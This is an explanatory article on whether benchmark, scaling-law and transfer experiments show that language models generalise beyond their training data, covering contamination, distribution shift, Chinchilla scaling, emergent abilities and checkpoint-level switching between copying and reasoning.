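# Scaling and generalisation experiments as evidence that an AI system goes beyond its training data

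## What it means to go beyond the training distribution

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after a given stretch of text. An automatic procedure called training adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters) until the predictions fit a large body of example text, so developers do not write the rules for this computation themselves. Whether such a system can also handle problems unlike its examples, which is called generalisation, is an old and still open question in machine learning. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months convinced that large language models generalise poorly, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. The article also notes that scientists disagree about whether these models can do more than reproduce and recombine what they were trained on.

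Both sides cite experiments, but how much an experiment proves depends on what "unlike its examples" means, which is hard to define.

### How developers train and test a model

Developers train current systems in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a very large collection of text, called the corpus. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each stage has its own examples, so a problem that is new relative to one stage may be familiar from another.

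The basic measure of success in pre-training is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. If a model gives probability 0.25 to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, about 1.39; at probability 0.5, the loss is 0.69. A low loss on the training text might reflect only memorization, so researchers hold out some text before training and measure the loss on it. A test on held-out examples from the same source as the training data is called an in-distribution test.

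A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, an early and influential benchmark for programming. It has 164 short problems, each with a description in words and several automatic checks on the answer. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, fine-tuned models of the GPT-3 family on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the hosting site GitHub and called the result Codex. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems in a single attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

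With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. The measure behind both figures is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed the checks, and averaged the following quantity over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

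pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. If a model gets a problem right in 10 of 200 attempts, that problem contributes a score of 5% to the average at k = 1 and more than 99.9% at k = 100. A model can therefore have a high pass@100 even if nearly all its attempts are wrong.

Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test, so a score obtained with a harness measures the model and the harness together.

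### The four-step inference

Getting from a test score to the conclusion that a system goes beyond its training takes four steps:

1. The system succeeds on a test.
2. The test lies outside its training.
3. The success is not due to memory, test-specific training or outside help.
4. The success predicts success on other new problems.

Codex is a good example of how much can go wrong at each of them, because its developers were careful and open about the difficulties.

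The figure of 70.2% depends on a choice about what counts as success. It applies only if somebody has the automatic checks and can use them to pick out the working program from among 100. Chen and colleagues call this person an oracle, and they point out that a programmer who wants one suggested line of code doesn't have one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tests Codex on 164 problems written by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many published sources, including more than ten public collections of answers to one programming contest site. The paper notes that writing the problems by hand does not guarantee that they are novel. One sample problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. Codex solves it in nine attempts out of ten, but the 54 million code repositories behind its training set almost certainly contained something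 similar.

A second model, Codex-S, received extra fine-tuning on correct, standalone functions, the same format as the benchmark problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt at each. Its gain over the first model may come partly from better programming and partly from familiarity with the format, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

People who cite a benchmark care most about predicting how the system will perform on other tasks, but they usually examine this step less than any other. Codex had trouble with descriptions that chained many operations together, so its success on short descriptions did not carry over to long ones. Ho similarly complains that performance is inconsistent even in programming, where money and data are plentiful.

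### Ways in which a test can differ from training

The training distribution is the range of examples, with their frequencies, from which a system's training data came. Formally it is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and answers y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) gives how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) gives the probability of each answer to a given input, which amounts to the task. For a language model in pre-training, x is the text so far and y is the next token. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training data in a stated way, and the difference can lie in p(x), p(y | x) or both. Suppose a developer has trained a model to sort software reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

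| Difference | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | p(x): the test has inputs that training gave almost no probability | Reviews in a language absent from training |
| New frequencies | p(x): familiar inputs, in other proportions | One-line reviews, rare in training, make up half the test |
| New rule | p(y given x): the same input now calls for another answer | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara |
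| New combinations | p(x): familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement | Training had "not" and "unbearable" but never "not unbearable" |
| Greater length | p(x): longer inputs than any in training | Training stopped at 50 words and the test has 500 |
| Later date | p(x), and sometimes p(y given x) as well | New products appear and slang changes its meaning |

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) give the mascara example in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review that classifies 449 papers on generalisation in language processing. They call a change in p(x) alone a covariate shift, a change in p(y | x) alone a label shift, and a change in both a full shift. Experimenters use combination, length and date to divide examples into training and test sets, and these properties add no new factor to the formula.

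The distinction matters most when the test applies a new rule. If the test requires a different answer to an input than training taught, a model that learned the training rule perfectly will fail, and nobody can say what good generalisation would have been. Researchers usually solve this by adding the missing information to the input, for instance the words "mascara review", which turns the new rule into a new input. Every instruction typed to a chatbot supplies this information in the same way by naming the task, so the test no longer contradicts the training and differs from it only in what it asks about.

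### Why "outside" is hard to establish

Checking any of these differences requires access to the training data, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems because developers keep the data secret. Hupkes and colleagues found many papers that claimed to test generalisation without checking that the training and test data differed at all. In some cases the data were unavailable, and in others nobody had looked. They put these papers in a separate category called "assumed shift".

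Some developers publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI has done so for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching the data. One model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes a response from the model and, in about 4.5 seconds, finds passages that also occur word for word in the training data. When the model correctly answered a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the search found one line of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in data from the later training stages. The model could therefore have learned the line from that data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

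Finding no match in the training data is weak evidence that a problem is new, because the data may contain the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data of a later model in the same family for semantic duplicates, which are items so close in content to a test question that learning to solve them is enough to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks. These figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only 1% of the pre-training text. The best standard filter that developers use to clean their data removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

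One way to test whether a system goes beyond its training data is to invent material that nobody can have written before. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) does this with tasks based on made-up language rules. One check is to search open corpora for the test strings. Another is to count how many tokens the correct answers need. The program that splits text into tokens uses few of them for common sequences, so an answer that needs many tokens for its length is unlike common training text. About half of the rules clearly pass. Checks like these make word-for-word recall implausible, but the corpus could still hold another puzzle with the same structure.

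The safest way to test a model beyond its training data is to control that data from the start. It is hard to say what lies outside the training data of a very large model, so *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) begins with a small one, trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then puts typing errors into the test. Misspelled words are outside this model's training data by construction. That certainty holds only for the small model, so the argument about commercial systems has to extrapolate from it.

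### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often frame the dispute in terms of interpolation, which is prediction between known points, and extrapolation, which is prediction beyond them. Critics of neural networks have long held that the networks can only interpolate. The difference is plain on a line, but in many dimensions it needs a definition, and the usual one relies on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. If the points were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. Prediction counts as interpolation if the new point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

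Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that interpolation practically never happens under this definition. A new point falls outside the hull if it lies beyond all the earlier points in even one direction, and in hundreds of dimensions almost every new point does. They cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

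To address the objection that networks do not work on raw pixels, they repeated the count on the internal features of a trained image network. When they kept only 10 of the 512 feature dimensions, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 30 dimensions, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs.

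These were ordinary held-out images from the same sources as the training data. The result therefore shows that the definition counts everything as extrapolation, even the easiest test, and not that image networks achieve something remarkable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made the same point a year earlier, and reported finding no existing definition of the two words in the machine-learning literature.

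Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected to the choice of space. He compressed the 128 feature values of several small image networks and found that 8 numbers, sometimes 4, were enough to keep the classification accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so the same kind of network was interpolating. Being inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the network classified an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, and accuracy fell as the distance grew.

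The two sides nearly agree on this point, since Balestriero and colleagues also concluded that the convex hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise. A developer who claims extrapolation in the hull sense is saying only that the data have many dimensions. Critics who reply that this is "mere interpolation" have chosen a space in which the points lie close together. Both terms are uninformative unless the speaker specifies the space and the measure.

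Bonnasse-Gahot's distance looks like a more promising way to measure how far a test lies outside the training distribution, but it has the same dependence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises tools that flag an input when its features lie far from those of the training data. These tools detect unusual features, but a network may assign ordinary features to an input from a very different source if training never required it to distinguish such inputs from the training data. The best measure of distance also depends on what the out-of-distribution inputs are like, which the designer does not know beforehand. Human intuition is no more reliable. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) inspected materials science tests meant to be out-of-distribution and found that most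 contained data from regions that the training set covered well.

### New to the system and new to its developer

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, graded systems by how much novelty they can handle. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game, so that it never meets a new situation. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known distribution for a known task, as when an image classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole family of tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not foresee. His example is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, an ability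 he attributed in 2019 to humans and perhaps some other animals.

On Chollet's scale, an in-distribution test can show at most local generalisation. An out-of-distribution test might show more, depending on how far the shift goes, but the levels are qualitative and give no measurement to settle borderline cases. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the essayist shash42 prefers to replace the levels with a continuous spectrum of how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen.

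Chollet's other distinction has proved more useful for judging experiments. A problem that was not in a system's training data may still be familiar to its developers, who can write their knowledge into the program or choose training data that contain it. Chollet calls success on problems new to the system "system-centric" generalisation, and success on problems new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware" generalisation. He says early programs that solved puzzles from human intelligence tests failed the stricter, developer-aware standard because the programmers had worked out the general form of the puzzles and the machine merely applied the solution. He built the puzzle benchmark ARC, now ARC-AGI, with that standard in mind.

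The stricter standard catches a fault that searching the training data would not reveal. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about pictures, designed so that the common answers in the test differ from those in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that most published methods exploited knowledge of this construction. For example, where "no" had been the usual answer in training, a method could simply lean towards "yes". The test questions were new to those systems, but the scores partly reflected their developers' knowledge of how the test was built. shash42 argues that with today's budgets a description of the test may be enough, since a developer can pay for training data that fit it. The inference therefore has to account for test-specific training as well as memory, because a developer can train a system for a test without having the exact questions.

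### A hard case: an unseen multiplication

Suppose a model's training corpus includes textbooks on long multiplication, and someone asks it to multiply two eight-digit numbers. The corpus almost certainly does not contain that problem. There are about 8.1 × 10^15 ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, and even if each of the 4.6 trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues index were a different problem, they would cover fewer than one pair in 1,700. Is a correct answer evidence that the model has gone beyond its training distribution?

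Under the formal definition, whether a new pair of numbers is outside the training distribution depends on whether it comes from the same source as the training examples. If the textbooks work examples with randomly chosen eight-digit numbers, a new pair chosen the same way is in-distribution, even if nobody has ever written that problem down. If the worked examples stop at three digits, the same pair is outside the distribution because its numbers are longer. In both cases, the rule of multiplication is the same, and the model has already seen the single-digit products in other combinations. The frequency of the numbers also matters. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) notes that arithmetic accuracy rises with how often the numbers involved occur in the training corpus.

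Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if it states a more general task that includes the test question. This definition is sensible for a benchmark of programming problems. But if it is applied to a general method such as long multiplication, a textbook chapter on the method would make every multiplication question count as contaminated. The definition then doesn't distinguish between having seen the answer and having learned how to find it, which is the distinction in dispute.

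Chollet's scale also has the odd result that a pocket calculator does not generalise at all, because its method provably works for every number that fits its display. If training had built a flawless multiplication procedure inside the model, running that procedure would show no generalisation either. Any achievement would have come earlier, when training turned a verbal description and some examples into a working procedure.

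Whether that happened depends on how the model works internally, and mistakes are often better evidence of this than correct answers. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model's working for 983 × 43. The model gets every partial product right but adds them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269, so it has the parts of the method but cannot combine them. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to several small models. When the small Qwen models, from the Chinese firm Alibaba, got the last digit wrong, it was mostly still correctly odd or even. Neither recalling stored answers nor following the textbook method would be likely to produce such errors. The models seem to use something in between, a set of partial regularities that often agree with the rule. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure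 Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a small model trained on every possible two-digit addition fails on three digits, although its training covered every single-column step that the longer sums need.

All these models are small, so the results don't establish a limit for large systems. They do show that a tester would have to vary the length of the numbers, because one correct product is very weak evidence of a general procedure. If a system without a calculator consistently gave correct products for numbers much longer than those in any worked example, that would be good evidence that training had produced the general procedure. But the developers already knew that procedure and textbooks explain it, so the result would be little evidence of whether the same system could find a method that nobody had written down.

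## What a scaling law predicts

The models in those multiplication tests were small, and a developer can fairly reply that larger ones do better. Developers usually support that reply with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its computing budget. Researchers have used such formulas to predict loss accurately, but people often cite them in support of broader claims.

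### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers train a series of models that differ in size, in the amount of training text, or in both, and measure each model's loss on held-out text. They plot the loss against size on logarithmic axes. If the points lie close to a straight line, the relation is a power law, so each doubling of size multiplies the loss by the same factor. The researchers then extend the line to a scale far beyond any they have tried and, if they can afford it, train one large model to check whether its loss falls on the line. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers fit curves to inexpensive runs and use them to choose the size, data and duration of an expensive one.

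Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the method standard. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up, and the researchers set aside 660 million of its 22.9 billion tokens for testing. They fitted three formulas:

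L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

L is the loss on held-out text, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training computation when the developer uses it as efficiently as possible. Each formula applies when the other quantities are plentiful. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, since they change with how the software splits text into tokens.

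The exponents are small, so even large increases in scale lower the loss only slightly. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the lines at the upper end, but they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

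Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training.

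The formula matters in practice because training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any increase on size, so that ten times the budget would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase. They tested this with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their fit implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much data, would be better. They trained this model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%,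 more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

### What later work revised

Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's team both found smooth curves but gave opposite advice about where to spend money. The disagreement comes partly from how Kaplan's team trained their models. Adjustments to a model's parameters shrink over a training run according to a schedule, and the team used one schedule length for all their models. Losses measured partway through a long schedule are worse than those of a run planned to stop there, so training on less data looked less effective than it is. Many of the team's models were also very small. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, cite other researchers' finding that leaving the vocabulary parameters out of N also contributed.

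The Chinchilla constants had an error of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the results. Its stated margin of error was so narrow that it would have needed about 600,000 training runs. Taken at face value, the published constants called for about 70 training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself had 20. The new fit is

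L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and it puts the best ratio at about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods of estimation. The ratio has held up since. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts behind it were ambiguous by up to 15%, and that using any of the three possible counts hardly moved it.

Developers now often choose to train models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that a small model trained for much longer is cheaper to run.

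None of this overturned the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale, but it does show that a curve can fit well inside the range of the experiments and still predict poorly outside it. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own data, where straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs gave different optimal model sizes at large compute budgets.

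### Larger models on familiar text

In all these experiments, the researchers extrapolate in scale. They measure the loss on text from the same source as the training text, so the test stays in-distribution however large the model becomes. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss for their fits instead of the loss on a held-out set. They reasoned that their models had not yet run through the whole corpus, so nearly every token was new to the model when it came up.

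This is generalisation in the sense usual in statistics. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, define it as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. A scaling law therefore supports the first step of the four-step inference, success on a test, and leaves the second, that the test lies outside the training, untouched. (Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on books and Wikipedia, where it fell in parallel, but that is evidence about transfer.)

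The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide large changes in a particular ability. Defenders of scaling have some reason to say that a model that predicts web text better has also improved at mathematics and programming, since the text includes proofs and programs. But suppose one token in every 100,000 completes a multi-step calculation, and a larger model raises its probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, while the average loss falls by only 0.00002. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, which is roughly 900 times as much. A model could therefore gain or lose the ability to do such calculations without a visible change in the loss curve.

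Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on simple stories and tracked which patterns in the data were driving the improvement at each moment. The models learned strong patterns before weaker ones, and the larger models learned more of the weak ones before they stopped improving. A weak pattern could be a rare fact or a rarely used rule, so the finding is compatible with larger models having either better memory or better reasoning.

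Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in task scores. The Epoch AI formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 13.5% and 13.9% for the correct next token, yet the models' MMLU scores differed by over 7 points. Forecasting abilities from loss therefore requires a second formula that links loss to task scores.

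### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which that link seemed to break. Models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. If abilities appear this way, we can't predict from small models what a large one will be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose, for simplicity, that a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. The usual scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right.

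| Probability that each step is right | Loss per step | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such problems, and its developers would conclude that it cannot do them at all, even though it gets half the steps right. Between the last two rows, accuracy on each step rises by nine percentage points, which is enough to take the model from usually failing a problem to usually solving it. If the developers counted correct steps instead of correct answers, they would see steady progress from the first row to the last.

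The argument shows that scores can jump without a sudden change in the model, but it is less clear whether this explains every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that using a different measure sometimes removes the jump, while other cases have stayed "stubbornly emergent", a phrase they take from Zhao and colleagues. Du and colleagues tied some of the jumps to particular levels of loss, below which performance begins to improve.

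The scoring argument is also less reassuring in practice, because a person who needs a correct ten-step answer experiences the change from 35% to 90% as a new ability, even if the individual steps improved gradually. The dispute is about how predictable an ability is, which is a separate question from whether it goes beyond the training data. A skill could appear suddenly because the model learned a pattern that was common in its corpus, or it could grow smoothly and still apply to problems unlike anything in that corpus.

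### How well researchers can predict task scores

The table suggests a way to forecast the score from the loss per step, ℓ. The chance of getting all ten steps right is e^(−10ℓ), so the negative logarithm of the score is ten times the loss per step. If that loss falls as a power law with computation, so does the negative logarithm of the score, and plotting it on logarithmic axes gives a straight line where the raw score had a jump. OpenAI used a similar transformation for GPT-4 in 2023. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, the programming benchmark that Chen's team had introduced, from models with as little as a thousandth of the computation. Some individual problems did not improve steadily.

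Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this approach most thoroughly. Working at Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and related computation directly to the score:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs on twelve benchmarks and used it to predict the results of larger runs, with up to 6.7 times the computation. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. This direct method also did better than the older two-stage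 method, which predicts the loss and then uses it to predict the score, so that the errors accumulate.

Lourie and colleagues had reached a much less encouraging result a few months earlier. They re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had tested models of different sizes, and checked how often the score followed a simple curve as the loss changed. It did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, the scores jumped, fluctuated, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or showed no trend.

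The choice of held-out text mattered too. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models trained on one web corpus looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in one laboratory's experiments and irregularly in another's, even though the two used some of the same training corpora. One difference was that the second laboratory used fewer answer choices.

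These findings conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and well-known benchmarks, and they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues counted every task, including those on which the models may have been too small to show any ability, and they acknowledge that better methods may improve the results. Prediction works when the recipe stays the same, the jump in scale is modest and the ability has already begun to show. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a similar estimate. For the models and benchmark it studied, forecasts of single-attempt pass rates were useful if the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

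Leaving out runs that score near chance is statistically sensible, but it removes the cases that the emergence dispute was about. A developer can use the Apple formula to predict how much an ability will improve once a small model has some of it, but not to predict which abilities absent from small models will appear in larger ones.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries to predict task accuracy earlier by tracking other quantities that change smoothly throughout training. It extrapolates accuracy across an increase in computation of about 18 times, but still on a benchmark that the researchers already have.

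Developers keep training commercial models after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training computation. It also cites evidence that training on the test tasks can make scores look more predictable. A neat trend across released models may therefore partly reflect test-specific training, which the third step of the inference is supposed to rule out.

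### When larger models do worse

Larger models score lower on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and collected eleven. One task is to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. The right answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to answer 3, because they had learned the usual value of π more firmly.

Most of these trends did not last in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the same eleven tasks on larger models, with up to five times the computation. Scores still fell with size on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. This weakens the case critics could make from the earlier results, that scale strengthens memory at the expense of following the problem at hand.

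Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore have underestimated the larger models' performance on most of these tasks. This is a reason for caution both for critics who extend a falling trend and for developers who extend a rising one, since both assume that the trend will continue. The recovery also does not establish that the larger models had learned to follow unfamiliar instructions in general, because the tasks were by then a known and fairly small set.

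### Switching between copying and generalising

In the π task, a familiar pattern conflicts with the instructions in the prompt. In the May 2026 blog post *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues used such conflicts to track individual models through training. They chose OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and the Swiss model family Apertus (8 and 70 billion) because the developers of both had published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

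Each test offers a tempting wrong answer that the model could reach by matching a surface pattern. The main set has six tests:

| Test | Example | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | The examples in the prompt label good reviews "negative", and a good review follows | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Every example equation has the solution 83, and the next one does not | 83 | 16 |
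| Successive answers | The example sums come to 1, 2 and 3, and the next is 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible claims | "The North Star is the brightest star in the night sky" | True | False |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | Ball costs $0.10 | Ball costs $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | 90 ordinary facts about a historical figure, then a question about his doctor | No set answer | The doctor's name |

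Wen and colleagues found that models switched back and forth between the third and fourth columns during training, rather than moving gradually from the third to the fourth as people usually assume. On the test with successive answers, the larger OLMo 3 model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks rose smoothly over the same training, so someone watching only those benchmarks would have missed the switches.

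In this test, an accuracy of 0% means only that the model gave the pattern's answer a higher probability than the correct one every time, not necessarily that it lost the ability entirely. A small shift in probabilities could in principle cause a large swing in accuracy, the same scoring problem raised in the emergence dispute. Wen and colleagues therefore also tracked the difference between the two probabilities, and they concluded that all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the swings.

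One more training step hardly changed the results, which suggests that the switches are more than momentary fluctuations. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Undertraining was not the cause, since the models had 9 to 90 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training.

Larger size helped to a limited extent. When the labels on film reviews were flipped, the small models kept to the usual meanings and scored below 50% throughout, while the large ones often followed the examples in the prompt. The large models showed the same switching on harder tasks. They also behaved more consistently across datasets, although consistency was low overall. With flipped labels, a checkpoint's success on reviews barely predicted its success on news topics.

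Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for capacity inside a model, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. In a small trial, they continued training one checkpoint on selected data and could steer it steadily towards copying or calculating. This supports the idea, but it comes from one test on one model. The tests are all deliberately simple, and none requires a skill that was missing from the training data. They measure whether a model uses a method it already has when a shortcut is available.

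The results still count against treating the loss, or a smooth benchmark curve, as a summary of how a model will generalise. Wen and colleagues tested whether the toy tests predicted performance on other tasks. They took two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3 model, one that did well on the toy tests and a later one that did badly, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint improved much more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It also did better than the final version of the model, even though the extra pre-training had improved performance on in-distribution tests.

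## How performance changes when the test data differ from the training data

Scaling laws predict a model's loss on text like its training data, but developers also want to know how much training on one kind of data improves performance on another, which researchers call transfer. Kaplan's team saw an early sign of transfer on books and Wikipedia, but those are mostly English prose, like the web pages in the training data. Later experiments used test data that differed more from it.

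### Transfer measured in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much a model gains from English text when it has to predict Python programs. They worked at OpenAI and expressed the answer as an amount of data:

1. Train models from scratch on different amounts of Python, and plot the loss against the amount.
2. Take a model of the same size that has already trained on English text, and fine-tune it on a small quantity of Python, D_F characters.
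3. Measure its loss on held-out Python, and find on the plot how much Python a model trained from scratch needs to reach the same loss.
4. Subtract D_F. The remainder, D_T, is the "effective data transferred", the extra Python that the English text was worth.

They repeated this for many model sizes and many values of D_F, and found that a power law fitted the results:

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

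N is the number of parameters, counted as in Kaplan's formulas. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python (several thousand lines), D_F^0.18 is about 9.68 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. The English text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off their measured curves for this case, so the formula underestimates the value by about a factor of two here.

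Ten times as many parameters make D_T 2.4 times as large, so a bigger model gets more out of the same English text. This supports the developers' side of the argument. Ten times as much fine-tuning data raises D_T by only half, so the ratio of D_T to fine-tuning data falls from 475 to 72.

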